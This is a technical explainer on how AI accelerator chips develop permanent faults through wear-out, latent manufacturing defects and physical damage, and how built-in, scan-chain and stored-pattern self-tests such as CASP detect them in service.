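# Online self-test of AI accelerators: detecting wear-out and physical damage in service

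## Accelerators, permanent faults and self-test

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, most of which is matrix multiplication. Data centres use large accelerators to train and run models, and cars, cameras and phones contain smaller ones. Like any chip, an accelerator can develop a lasting defect after it leaves the factory, through wear, a hidden manufacturing flaw or physical damage. Some defects stop the chip from working, but others only alter some of the numbers it computes. The software then keeps using the wrong numbers because nothing has reported an error.

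Online self-test, in which a chip tests its own circuits while in service, is one way to find such defects. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) describes a test engine that Google built into the matrix units of Ironwood, its seventh-generation Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The next training chip, TPU 8t, tests itself during idle cycles, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The design of such tests depends heavily on how the hardware multiplies matrices.

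### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

A neural network layer computes each output by multiplying every input by a stored weight and adding up the products. Doing this for many sets of inputs is the same as multiplying a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. A systolic array performs this multiplication on a grid of processing elements, each with a multiplier, an adder and a few registers (small stores that hold one number each). The elements pass data to their neighbours every clock cycle, so the array doesn't have to access memory in the middle of a multiplication.

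In a weight-stationary array, each element keeps one weight while inputs and sums move past it. The element in row *k* and column *n* holds the weight that connects input *k* to output *n*. In each cycle, it multiplies the input arriving from the left by its weight and adds the product to the partial sum arriving from above. It then passes the new sum down and the input to the right. The example array in *SPMW* (2026), a programming model for accelerator design, works this way with 8-bit inputs and 32-bit sums. The sums need the extra bits because they grow as each row adds a product.

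An example array has two rows and two columns, with weights 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. It receives two sets of inputs, (5, 6) and then (7, 8). The correct outputs are 5×1 + 6×3 = 23 and 5×2 + 6×4 = 34 for the first set, and 31 and 46 for the second. The array loads the weights in cycles 1 and 2, one row per cycle, and then computes as follows.

| Cycle | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
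|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5×1 = 5 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = **23** | – |
| 5 | – | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = **31** | 10 + 6×4 = **34** |
| 6 | – | – | – | 14 + 8×4 = **46** |

The second number of each set enters one cycle late, so that the 6 reaches the bottom row at the same time as the sum it belongs to. *ArrayFlex* (Peltekis, Filippas and colleagues, 2022) gives the total for an array of *R* rows and *C* columns that processes *T* sets of inputs as 2*R* + *C* + *T* − 2 cycles, which is 6 here. Loading takes *R* cycles, the first input needs *C* − 1 more to reach the last column, the sums need *R* − 1 to descend, and the sets take *T*. On a large array, the part of the total that does not depend on *T* is considerable. A 128 by 128 array needs 510 cycles for 128 sets of inputs, and each element does useful work in only a quarter of them. With 4,096 sets, the share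 rises to 91 per cent.

Google's arrays grew from 128 by 128 elements in 2017 to 256 by 256 in Ironwood, but many network layers are larger than that. The software therefore cuts the weight matrix into tiles the size of the array and runs them one after another. A tile that covers only some of the inputs produces only part of each sum, so accumulators below the array add the parts together. *SystolicAttention* (2025) describes this arrangement as common to open-source designs and commercial ones such as Amazon's NeuronCore.

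Peltekis and colleagues use as an example a layer of the image-recognition network ResNet-34 that has 2,304 inputs, 256 outputs and 196 sets of inputs. On a 128 by 128 array, this layer needs 18 × 2 = 36 tiles of 578 cycles each, or 20,808 cycles. Each processing element holds 36 different weights during this layer and is then reused for the next, so a defect in one element can affect computations throughout the network. Vacca, Ajmone and Sterpone make this point in *RunSAFER*, which proposes a self-test for such arrays.

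Graphics processing units (GPUs) instead spread the same arithmetic over thousands of small units. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains that these units read operands from registers or shared memory and store intermediate results there for every calculation. Modern GPUs also have many separate tensor cores, each of which multiplies small blocks of matrices. (Google uses the name TensorCore for the whole processor that surrounds a TPU's matrix units.) A GPU assigns work to its cores while the program runs, whereas a compiler plans a TPU's work in advance, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. A defective GPU core may therefore spoil different parts of a job on different runs, while a defective element in a systolic array affects the same position in every tile.

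An edge accelerator, the kind found in a car or a camera, is often a small systolic array beside a general-purpose processor. In Vacca and colleagues' prototype, an ARM processor controls the array and manages its fault information. The main difference for testing is that a small device may have no second accelerator to take over when a test finds a fault, whereas a data centre can move the work to another chip.

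### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, all of which everyday speech calls "faults". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise.

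Suppose that one wire in the two-by-two array above is bad, so the bit worth 4 always reads 1 in the sum that the top-right element sends down. This is a stuck-at fault, a fault model in which one signal keeps the same value whatever the circuit computes. For the inputs (5, 6), the element should send 10, which is 8 + 2. The stuck bit turns the 10 into 14, and the bottom of the column delivers 38 instead of 34. For the inputs (7, 8), the correct sum is already 14, or 8 + 4 + 2, so the defect is present but not active, and the column delivers the correct 46.

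Whether the error becomes a failure depends on how the rest of the system uses the number. If the network only picks the larger of its two outputs, the error has no effect, because 38 is larger than 23, as the correct value of 34 would have been. If the device raises an alarm for any value above 36, the error causes a false alarm.

The stuck bit would not crash the program, because it changes a number and leaves instructions and memory addresses alone. The value 38 is as valid an integer as 34, and it arrives in the same cycle. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, call this outcome silent data corruption, in which the application ends normally and reports no error, but its output differs from that of an error-free run. This differs from the "silent failure" of the 2004 taxonomy, in which a system delivers nothing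 at all. A chip that silently corrupts data on one occasion can crash or hang on another, and in an array that uses floating-point numbers, a stuck bit in an exponent may produce values so large that somebody notices.

The stuck bit is a permanent fault because the defect stays in the circuit. A transient fault, such as a bit flip caused by a single ionizing particle striking the chip, happens once and leaves no lasting defect. Repeating a calculation normally removes a transient error, but repeating it in the same way on the same defective element may reproduce an error caused by a permanent fault.

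Intermittent faults are a kind of permanent fault. The defect is always present but produces errors only at some voltages, temperatures or clock frequencies, or with some patterns of data. A test that exposed the defect yesterday may pass today, so one pass does not show that a chip is sound. When Google returned suspect chips for analysis, the vendors could not reproduce any misbehaviour in 36 per cent of them. Mitra and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between the vendors' test environments and production systems, but also to design bugs and to sound chips returned along with defective ones. Older work by Avižienis and colleagues uses "intermittent" differently, to cover both transient physical faults and hard-to-reproduce design faults.

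### What a self-test needs

A self-test needs a stimulus, a known correct response, a comparison of that response with the actual one, and an action to take if they differ. With the example's weights still loaded, a test could feed in (5, 6), for which the correct outputs are 23 and 34. The defective array would return 23 and 38, exposing the stuck bit. Feeding in (7, 8) would miss the fault, because the array would return the correct outputs, 31 and 46. Much of the work in designing a self-test is choosing stimuli that activate faults and carry the resulting errors to a point that the test checks.

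The correct response to a test can be stored in advance. In CASP, a scheme described by Mitra and colleagues, off-chip flash memory holds both the test patterns and the expected responses. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) instead calculates the correct response from the weights that the running application has already loaded. A healthy chip can also be simulated, but simulation is orders of magnitude slower than the chip itself, so obtaining the expected values of internal signals this way is nearly impossible for all but the shortest system-level tests.

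Peltekis and colleagues avoid a dedicated comparison circuit by having the array's own accumulators add the negative of the expected sum to the actual sum, so that a result of zero means a pass. Whatever hardware makes the comparison can itself be defective, and can then raise a false alarm or miss a real error.

The response to a fault depends on how much hardware the owner can do without. Google takes defective TPUs out of production immediately, uses optical switches to connect the remaining machines around them, and repairs them later. A device with a single accelerator might instead stop using the damaged part, if the test indicates roughly where the damage is.

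In a factory, a separate machine connected to the chip usually supplies the test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected results. Built-in self-test puts both functions on the chip itself, so the test can run wherever the chip is. Google uses Ironwood's self-test engine during manufacturing, during burn-in at the data centre (a period of deliberate hard running before real work), and in operation. The term's boundary is a little vague, since CASP relies on test hardware inside the chip but fetches its patterns from outside. Mitra and colleagues contrast CASP with older built-in self-test, which generates pseudo-random patterns on the chip and is hard to update after manufacture.

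### How tests differ

A factory test uses external equipment before the chip ships, and manufacturers often regard more than several minutes per chip as impractical. An in-field test is any later test, including one that a data centre runs on a new machine before giving it any work. It can last for hours and can catch defects that developed after the chip left the factory. But the chip must control its own voltage and clock during an in-field test, and temperature is even harder to control.

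In-field tests are online if the device stays in service and offline if it must be withdrawn. In Google's data centres, online tests use spare cycles at times of low demand and cause no downtime noticeable to users. Offline tests run after operators have drained a machine of work or taken it away for repairs. An online test may still briefly interrupt normal work on the array. The test by Peltekis and colleagues takes over the array for four test vectors each time a new tile of weights arrives, then the application resumes with its weights intact. Even short interruptions need scheduling, which Strauch (2024), in *Non-interfering On-line and In-field SoC Testing*, treats as a major difficulty for the operating system.

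Tests also differ in how they reach the circuit. A structural test uses added hardware, typically scan chains, which link the chip's flip-flops (one-bit stores) into long shift registers so that test values can go in and results can come out. A functional test runs ordinary programs and compares their outputs with known answers. In the example, a structural test could try to set the stuck bit to 0 and would then read back a 1, while a functional test needs inputs for which the error reaches the bottom of the column.

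Mitra and colleagues see promise in scan tests because tools can generate the patterns automatically and measure them against a list of modelled faults, whereas the thoroughness of program-based tests is unclear. But Google built Ironwood's engine, which applies functional patterns, partly to catch chips that pass structural tests. This engine is built into the chip, so built-in tests are not always structural.

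All of these tests use data chosen for the purpose. The alternative is to check real work, for example by adding checksums to a matrix multiplication or by doing part of it twice. Ironwood has a replay unit that randomly samples operations from running programs and repeats them on different lanes of the vector processor, in instruction slots that would otherwise be empty. According to Jouppi and colleagues, this replay has consistently identified defective units that every other screening method missed.

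Checking real work tests the chip under the voltages, temperatures and data it meets in service, and can also catch transient errors. But it detects an error only after the chip has made one, while a test before the computation can find the fault before any work is lost. It also misses faults that the current data do not activate. If the example array receives only (7, 8), a check will find no error because the results are correct.

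In Google's record for one large server platform, testing before deployment found 12 per cent of the defective machines, and online and offline tests together found another 29 per cent. Crashes and other suspicious events led engineers to 49 per cent, and checks inside users' software caught the remaining 10 per cent. Each figure counts only machines that the earlier stages had missed, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the methods. Still, tests with chosen data found about two in five of the machines identified, and the rest were found through their behaviour in ordinary use.

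## How accelerators fail in service

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces permanent faults to manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, latent defects that become active early in a chip's life, and wear-out. Physical damage to the package, the circuit board or the links between chips can also make an accelerator malfunction.

A fault's origin affects when and how to test for it. One thorough test before deployment could in principle find every defect that was already active when the chip left the factory, but latent defects and wear-out require repeated tests. Wear-out tends to slow circuits before it makes them fail outright, so a test that runs the chip below its normal speed may miss it.

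### How transistors and wires wear out

A transistor in a digital chip works as a switch. Current flows through its channel when the voltage on its gate passes a certain value, the threshold voltage. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. Wear-out can raise the threshold voltage, break down the insulating layer or damage the metal wires between transistors. (The memristive cells in some accelerators that compute inside memory wear out differently.)

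Bias temperature instability raises the threshold voltage of a transistor that stays switched on. According to *The Understanding and Compact Modeling of Reliability in Modern … Transistors* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), defects in the insulating layer capture charge from the channel. The transistor then passes less current and takes longer to switch, which slows the logic. Higher voltage, higher temperature and more time switched on all speed up the process. Part of the change reverses when the transistor switches off.

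Hot-carrier injection happens mainly while a signal is changing, when current flows through the transistor's channel under a strong electric field. Some electrons gain enough energy to break bonds between silicon and hydrogen atoms at the edge of the insulating layer. This raises the threshold voltage and makes it harder for charge to move, which again slows the logic. The damage is almost irreversible, and high voltage and frequent switching speed it up. Heat reduced the damage in older transistors with long channels, but generally increases it in those with short channels. Sun and colleagues add that FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors in recent chips, heat up as they operate because they shed heat poorly.

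Dielectric breakdown destroys the insulating layer. Under a steady electric field, defects build up in the layer until current can leak through it. A small leak may only slow the circuit, but the process usually ends in a hard failure, as *Implementation of Aging Mechanism Analysis and Prediction for XILINX 7-Series FPGAs* notes. The gate then no longer controls the transistor, and the signal the transistor drives may stay at 0 or 1. Higher voltage and temperature make the failure happen sooner.

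In electromigration, flowing electrons push metal atoms along the wires, which IEEE's *Semiconductor Device Reliability* describes as a transfer of momentum. The wire thins where atoms leave, which raises its resistance and delays signals, and it may eventually break. Atoms that pile up elsewhere can touch a neighbouring wire and cause a short circuit. A break or a short often leaves a signal stuck at one value. High current and high temperature are the main factors that speed up electromigration.

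One of these processes can also trigger another. The metal contact above a gate normally carries almost no current, so designers tend to ignore electromigration there. But Sun and colleagues describe transistors in which a partial breakdown of the insulator increased the current leaking through the gate. That current and the transistor's own heat then moved metal atoms in the contact, leaving voids.

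### From threshold drift to wrong results

Engineers usually describe the drift in threshold voltage with a power law:

Δ*V* = *A* · *t*ⁿ

Here Δ*V* is the rise in threshold voltage after time *t*, and *A* depends on supply voltage and temperature. The exponent *n* is well below 1, so the drift is fast at first and then slows. Sobas and Marc (2023), in *Degradation Measurement and Modelling under Ageing in a 16 nm FinFET FPGA*, fitted the same law to the slowing of real circuits and found exponents close to 0.25. In their model, *A* grows exponentially with voltage and rises with temperature. With *n* = 0.25, half of the drift expected over ten years occurs in the first sixteenth of that time, or seven and a half months.

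The drift matters because it slows transistors, and every signal must arrive before the next tick of the clock. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues, 2026) puts the drift at about 50 millivolts (mV) after ten years. It treats a transistor's delay as inversely proportional to the difference between the supply voltage and the threshold voltage. If the supply is 800 mV and the threshold starts at 300 mV, that difference shrinks from 500 to 450 mV over the ten years, and the delay grows by about 11 per cent.

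If the slowest path in the circuit took 88 per cent of a clock period when new, it now takes 98 per cent. Ageing has used up most of the 12 per cent margin, but the results are still correct. The last column of the table shows what happens if the same aged chip switches to a 600 mV supply to save power and slows its clock enough that a new chip at that voltage would again have a 12 per cent margin.

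| Age | Threshold drift | Slowest path at 800 mV (share of clock period) | Slowest path at 600 mV (share of clock period) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 mV | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 1 year | 28 mV | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| 3 years | 37 mV | 95.0% | **100.4%** |
| 10 years | 50 mV | 97.8% | **105.6%** |

After three years, this chip works at 800 mV but fails at 600 mV. Sarmadi and colleagues call the effect short-term ageing, because a drop in voltage can make previously harmless damage cause errors within hours. A self-test run only at 800 mV would pass the chip.

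A path that is too slow behaves like a transition fault. In the two-by-two array of the previous section, the top-right element sends down 10 for the first set of inputs and 14 for the second. In binary these are 1010 and 1110, so the bit worth 4 has to change from 0 to 1. If it changes too late, the element below receives 10 again, and the column outputs 42 instead of 46. If the inputs (7, 8) had come twice in a row, the second result would have been correct, because the bit would already have been 1. A test for a transition fault therefore needs two inputs in the right order, at full speed, whereas a single input can expose a stuck-at fault.

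A fault is intermittent if it appears only at some voltages, temperatures or clock frequencies. Manufacturing defects can also cause intermittent faults. Tyagi and colleagues explain that a partly damaged transistor or wire adds a small delay, which causes errors only when the remaining timing margin is too small. A complete break or short is more likely to act as a stuck-at fault, which does not depend on timing.

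The error a fault causes depends on where the fault is. Tyagi and colleagues simulated stuck-at faults in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU. In one example, a fault in a tensor core corrupted three-by-three patches of the output matrix, always in the same bit. A fault in a cache line corrupted a whole row. The defective element in the two-by-two array corrupts a single column.

Measured ageing can be much milder than in the worked example. Sobas and Marc ran 5,103 small test circuits on nine programmable chips for 8,000 hours, about eleven months, at up to 115 °C and up to 1.3 times the normal voltage. The worst delay grew by slightly more than 2 per cent, while the manufacturer's design software had left a margin of about 21 per cent. They estimated by extrapolation that half of the circuits would need around a million years to use up that margin, even at 115 °C and 1.15 times the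 normal voltage. The circuits were simple loops on general-purpose chips, so the result does not apply directly to an accelerator tuned to run close to its limits.

Such extrapolations are also sensitive to the exponent. *Hidden Order in the Apparent Chaos of Bias Temperature Instability* (Bernstein, 2026) reports exponents of 0.19, 0.26 and 0.36 for three neighbouring, nominally identical circuits that had aged under identical conditions on one chip. If all three had drifted by 10 mV after one year, they would reach about 15, 18 and 23 mV after ten. Bernstein argues that an average over many circuits hides these differences, and one slow path is enough to produce an error.

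### Uneven ageing in accelerators

Matrix multiplication puts uneven stress on a chip. *Building Reliable Arithmetic Multipliers Under NBTI Aging and Process Variations* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) simulated how often each transistor in an adder and a multiplier would be under stress. The stress was almost uniform in the adder but varied widely in the multiplier, so some of the multiplier's transistors would age much faster than others. The processing elements in a systolic array also do unequal amounts of work. For example, a layer with fewer outputs than the array has columns leaves some columns without useful work.

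Heidary and Joardar propose spreading the stress by occasionally changing the signs of both inputs to a multiplier. Multiplying −100 by −1 gives the same product as multiplying 100 by 1, but the bits inside the multiplier are different, so the stress falls on other transistors. In their simulations, this lengthened the multiplier's lifetime by up to 75 per cent. They defined the end of life as the moment when any one transistor's current had fallen by half, rather than as the first wrong product. The scheme requires knowing which transistors are likely to fail first, and they suggest that a factory test or a built-in self-test could identify them.

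The memory that holds the weights also ages unevenly. An accelerator uses the same weights for every input, so a memory cell may hold the same bit for long periods, which keeps the same transistors under stress. Caches in ordinary processors can even out the stress by periodically inverting their contents. *DNN-Life* (2021) points out that inverting the contents does not guarantee balanced stress when the same data keep coming back, as in neural networks.

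Several groups have used simulation to estimate how much such ageing would harm a network's output. Ramadan, Shomron and Gabbay (2025), in *The Effect of Asymmetric Transistor Aging on Systolic Arrays*, found that uneven ageing caused both persistent and passing errors in an array. When fewer than 1 per cent of events were passing errors, the accuracy of the image-recognition network ResNet-18 fell by 32 to 50 per cent. The paper calls these errors transient, but under the definitions used here they are a sign of intermittent faults, because they come from lasting wear.

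In a study that appeared in June 2026, Sarmadi and colleagues simulated a whole neural network built directly as a circuit, not as a systolic array. The network had four layers with 80 neurons in all and recognised handwritten digits. They modelled 14-nanometre (nm) transistors, calibrated the models against measurements of real transistors, and simulated the circuit's response to 500 images. They expressed ageing as the share of time a transistor spends under stress, so "30 per cent ageing" means 30 per cent of the time under stress, not 30 per cent of the chip's life.

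At 0.8 volts, accuracy fell by 30 per cent at an ageing level of 30 per cent, and by up to 70 per cent at a level of 35 per cent. At 0.6 volts, it fell by 55 per cent at a level of 20 per cent. The drop was steep because late signals most often corrupt the highest bits of a number, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

The clock in these simulations had no margin for ageing. Lengthening the clock period at 0.8 volts from 0.185 to 0.190 nanoseconds, a change of less than 3 per cent, kept accuracy stable until almost the end of the chip's life. The results therefore indicate a risk for chips that run with no timing margin, but they don't show that accelerators in service are losing accuracy in this way.

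### Physical damage

Physical damage often affects the connections around the chip. Tiny solder bumps join the chip to its package, and larger solder balls join the package to the circuit board. The chip, package and board expand by different amounts as they warm up, so every cycle of heating and cooling strains the solder. After many cycles it can crack. The two sides of a crack may still touch at some temperatures, so the connection can work in one test and fail in the next.

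The symptom depends on which connection fails. If a power connection breaks, the voltage in one region of the chip may drop and slow the logic there. If a data line from stacked memory (memory chips piled on one another beside the accelerator) breaks, the same bit may be wrong in every word that uses the line. The array would then multiply the wrong weights correctly, so a test of the array alone would find nothing. But memory interfaces and links between chips usually use error-detecting codes, so a weak line often first shows up as corrected errors or repeated transmissions.

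Electrical overstress is a voltage or current higher than the circuit can withstand, for example from a faulty power supply or a static discharge. It can immediately puncture a transistor's insulating layer or melt a wire, and the resulting short or break may behave as a stuck-at fault. A milder event may leave a weak spot that fails months later, when the damage is hard to tell apart from a manufacturing defect.

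Titan, an 18,688-GPU supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019, had bad connections twice. Before it passed final acceptance, the solder on its motherboards was found to contain too much gold, which can make solder brittle. The defect disrupted communication between the GPUs and the main processors, according to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*.

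In late 2015, after about three years of service, Titan's GPUs began to fail in growing numbers, in a pattern that looked like wear-out. The cause was the resistors on the GPU boards, not the transistors. *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* (Wang, Oral and colleagues) reports that the manufacturer had fitted the wrong type of resistor. Silver sulphide formed on these resistors and eventually broke the circuit. This could happen even in an idle GPU, as long as current reached the resistor. Each failure was permanent and stopped the GPU completely, so it did not corrupt data silently. A self-test of the GPU's arithmetic would probably have given no warning, because the arithmetic was correct until the resistor failed.

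### Is wear-out the main cause?

Google's record of its own data centres, which Mitra and colleagues published in 2025, suggests that defects missed by factory tests are a more important cause of hardware errors than engineers thought in the early 2010s. Engineers then saw ageing, radiation and unstable supply voltages as among the main causes, and paid much less attention to these defects.

The company estimates that about 5,000 in every million chips will show manufacturing defects during their lifetime that the factory's tests missed. The industry expects 100 to 500 per million. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. An operator with 10,000 chips should therefore expect about 50 defective ones, about ten of which will produce wrong results without warning. Google found similar problems in every type of computing chip it uses.

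These defective chips make frequent errors by hardware standards. In training jobs on accelerators already known to be defective, Google's checks found a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked running time, or about one every 1,100 hours. Tyagi and colleagues cite Google's estimate that silent data corruption occurred every week or two during its large Gemini training jobs.

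Mitra and colleagues divide manufacturing defects into those that cause errors from the start and latent defects that worsen in the field and cause early-life failures. For instance, a wire with a narrow spot may pass every factory test and then break within months because electromigration has little metal to remove there. The same physical process is also part of ordinary wear-out, but the flaw makes the wire fail sooner. Burn-in is meant to expose such defects before the chip ships, but it misses many of them.

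Google sent some of its defective chips back to their vendors for analysis, and 29 per cent of these were early-life failures. For another 28 per cent, the vendors found gaps in their original tests. Most of the remaining chips showed no fault at the vendor, and 7 per cent were damaged on the way there, which is not evidence of damage in service.

The 29 per cent describes a selected sample, not all defective chips, because Google returned fewer than 10 per cent of them and picked those that seemed worth studying. Vendors counted a chip as an early-life failure if it now failed tests that it had once passed, but a worn-out chip would also fit that definition. Mitra and colleagues do not blame end-of-life ageing because the failures usually came long before the chips reached their expected lifetime. This is a good argument against ordinary wear-out as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out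 that some chips aged unusually fast.

Intel's desktop processors are a confirmed case of fast ageing. Hannaford reports in *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* that high voltage and temperature aged a circuit that distributes the clock signal inside the processor cores, which made systems unstable. The causes included motherboard settings beyond Intel's guidance and processor code that requested too much voltage, even when the processor had little to do. Intel says that such events add up and raise the minimum voltage at which the processor works. These are not AI accelerators, but the case shows that a control error can cause wear-out within the first years of service.

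Other authors expect wear-out to become more common as transistors shrink. Heidary and Joardar call ageing a significant challenge in smaller technologies. *Beyond the Silicon Plateau*, a review of new transistor materials, predicts faster degradation below 3 nm because of stronger electric fields and defects where materials meet. Tyagi and colleagues say that permanent faults are becoming more common as the industry moves below 5 nm, but they include manufacturing defects as well as wear-out.

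None of these authors supports the forecast with counts of worn-out chips from the field, and Sobas and Marc found the opposite for the earlier step from 28 to 16 nm. Their 16 nm chips aged less than the 28 nm ones, by a factor of ten under normal conditions and 1.5 under severe ones. The newer chips had FinFETs and the older ones had flat transistors, so the change in design may have outweighed the effect of size. Google's eleven platforms, made in technologies from 22 to 5 nm, show no steady trend either. The number of chips that silently corrupt data ranges from 318 to 1,857 per million, with high and low values among both older and newer platforms. But the newer machines have had less time to wear out, and Google's tests have improved over the years. On present evidence, manufacturing defects cause more of the known problems than wear-out does, but it is not yet clear whether this holds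 below 5 nm.

### Field data that could separate the causes

The most useful record would give the age of each failed chip at failure and the current age of each chip still working. The failure rate among surviving chips should fall with age if early-life failures dominate, and rise if wear-out dominates. A total such as 5,000 per million over a lifetime could result from either pattern.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* uses data collected by Titan's operators and covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation. The data and analysis code are public. The researchers used survival analysis, a method used in medicine to compare how long patients live under different conditions. They found that failures were more frequent where cooling was worse and where GPUs had more work. Since a powered but idle GPU could also fail, the extra work may have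 mattered mainly because it produced heat.

*GPU age-aware scheduling to improve the reliability of leadership jobs on titan* reports that the laboratory also replaced about half of the GPUs, after which units with low and high failure rates ran side by side in the same large jobs. With old and new parts mixed, failure rates can be compared across ages under the same workload. But Titan's corroding resistors show that a failure rate that rises with age does not prove that transistors are wearing out. Finding the cause requires opening a random sample of the failed parts, and the chips that Google returned were not a random sample.

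Repeated measurements on working chips would also help distinguish wear-out from latent defects. An operator could record each chip's minimum working voltage or maximum speed when it is new and every few months afterward, perhaps with built-in delay monitors. Ordinary wear-out should cause gradual drift across many chips, and more drift in those that have run hot or at high voltage. A latent defect should instead make one circuit deteriorate while similar circuits beside it hardly change. The operator could also check records of temperature, voltage and hours of use to see whether a drifting chip had simply been used more heavily than the others.

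## Structural tests through scan chains and memory test circuits

A fault deep inside an array is hard to detect from outside because the faulty element receives its inputs from its neighbours, and its result passes through more arithmetic before anything can check it. Structural tests use added hardware to set and read the registers inside the circuit directly. Scan chains provide this access for logic, while memories and the links between chips need separate test circuits.

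### One scan test, step by step

A scan flip-flop is an ordinary flip-flop preceded by a multiplexer, a switch that selects one of two inputs. In normal mode, the flip-flop stores the output of the logic that feeds it (Gerstlauer, 2018, *System-on-Chip (SoC) Design Lecture 17*). In scan mode, it stores the value of the previous flip-flop in the chain, so the chain becomes a shift register.

The two-by-two array from the first section had a stuck bit in its top-right element, where the bit worth 4 always read 1. Suppose the bad wire runs from the element's adder to the register that stores its sum. A scan test begins by shifting in test values, one bit per cycle of a slow test clock, until the element's weight register holds 2 and its input register holds 5. The chip then returns to normal mode for one clock pulse, and the sum register captures the result. The result should be 1010, which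 is 10 in binary, but it is 1110. Back in scan mode, the chip shifts the captured bits out while shifting in the values for the next test. Comparing the captured bits with the expected 1010 shows that the bit worth 4 is wrong.

Detecting a transition fault requires two pulses at the chip's full clock speed. This time the test also puts a 7 in the input register of the top-left element. The first pulse moves the 7 into the top-right element, whose product starts to change from 1010 to 1110. The second pulse, one clock period later, captures the result. If the bit worth 4 changes too slowly, the register captures 1010 instead of 1110. The shifting can still be slow, because only the time between the two pulses matters.

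Shifting takes up most of the test time. If the longest chain has *L* flip-flops, a run of *N* patterns needs about (*N* + 1) × *L* shift cycles, so designers split the flip-flops into several chains that shift in parallel. Shifting can also draw more power than normal work because many flip-flops change value at once. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerator Testing Depends On DFT Innovations* (2026) warns that test patterns with too much switching can lower the supply voltage enough to make a working chip fail.

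### How software generates the patterns

Engineers usually create scan patterns with an automatic test pattern generation program. The program starts from a list of faults, such as every signal in the circuit stuck at 0 and stuck at 1. For each fault, it searches for flip-flop values that activate the fault and carry its effect to a flip-flop that the test can read. Strauch defines success as the observed output having opposite values in the sound and faulty circuits.

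For example, an AND gate may feed an OR gate, whose output goes to a flip-flop. To detect whether the AND gate's output is stuck at 0, the program sets both of its inputs to 1, which should make its output 1. The program also sets the OR gate's other input to 0, since a 1 there would hide the error. The flip-flop then captures 1 if the AND gate works and 0 if its output is stuck.

The program then simulates this pattern against the other faults on the list and crosses off any that the pattern detects. It repeats this until it has dealt with or given up on every fault. Scan chains make the search manageable because the program can set and read every flip-flop in them directly. It only has to analyze the logic between one set of flip-flops and the next, over one or two clock cycles.

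The number of patterns depends on the fault model. In *CASP*, Li, Makar and Mitra (2008) generated three sets of patterns for one of the eight identical cores in the OpenSPARC T1, an open-source server processor.

| Fault model | Patterns | Fault coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck-at | 609 | 99.49% |
| Transition | 1,206 | 95.96% |
| Delay, using detailed timing data | 5,738 | 93.55% |

Each percentage refers to a different list of modelled faults, and real defects often behave differently from the models.

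### Pseudo-random or stored patterns

The chip can generate test patterns or read them from storage. Logic built-in self-test usually generates them with a linear-feedback shift register, a short register that feeds a combination of its bits back into its input. In a three-bit version, each cycle moves the bits one place to the right, and the new first bit is 1 if exactly one of the old second and third bits was 1. Starting from 100, the register goes through 010, 101, 110, 111, 011 and 001 and returns to 100. A register with more bits produces a very long sequence that looks random but is the same on every run.

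A second register compresses the responses by mixing every captured bit into its contents. The number left at the end is called the signature. The chip therefore needs to store only a starting value and one correct signature. A defective chip can produce the correct signature by chance, which engineers call aliasing. With a 32-bit signature, the chance is roughly one in four billion.

Low coverage is a more serious problem. Suppose a signal should turn on only when 20 particular bits are all 1. To detect this signal stuck at 0, a pattern must set all 20 bits to 1, which a random pattern does about once in a million tries. A pattern-generation program sets them directly. *A Review of Structural Testing Methods for ASIC based AI Accelerators* (Saeed, Tunio and colleagues, 2023) also lists long test times and high power among the drawbacks of pseudo-random tests.

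Some flip-flops may hold unpredictable values, for instance when they come from uninitialized memory. One such bit can change the whole signature, so stored patterns can come with a mask that marks the bits to ignore.

Saeed and colleagues describe an AI chip that combines the two methods, with logic self-test covering most faults and stored patterns covering the rest. The chip, made by the British company Graphcore, has 24 billion transistors and consists largely of 304 identical blocks, so the engineers could design the test circuits once and repeat them. The Chinese company Enflame sends each stored pattern to many identical cores of its accelerator at once, but shifting the patterns draws power, which limits how many cores can be tested together.

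### CASP: testing one core while the others work

CASP, the stored-pattern scheme mentioned in the first section, stands for "Concurrent Autonomous chip self-test using Stored test Patterns". It keeps its test patterns in flash memory or on a hard disk outside the chip. These can be the factory test patterns or more thorough ones that would take too long to run in a factory. The manufacturer can replace them with a software update.

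For the OpenSPARC T1, Li and colleagues added a small test controller to the chip, which takes the cores out of service one at a time. A test has four phases:

1. The controller selects the next core in turn.
2. It stops the core from starting new instructions and waits for those already under way to finish. The core's state, such as its program counters and control registers, goes into 12,526 spare "shadow" flip-flops, because scanning would overwrite it. The controller also empties the core's data cache, since the core cannot respond if another core changes the same data during the test. Messages for the core wait in a queue.
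3. The controller fetches a pattern, its expected response and its mask into a buffer on the chip. It then runs the scan test and compares the results.
4. If the core passes, the controller restores its state, reopens communication and restarts it. If the core fails, the controller can start whatever recovery the system offers, such as returning to an earlier saved state.

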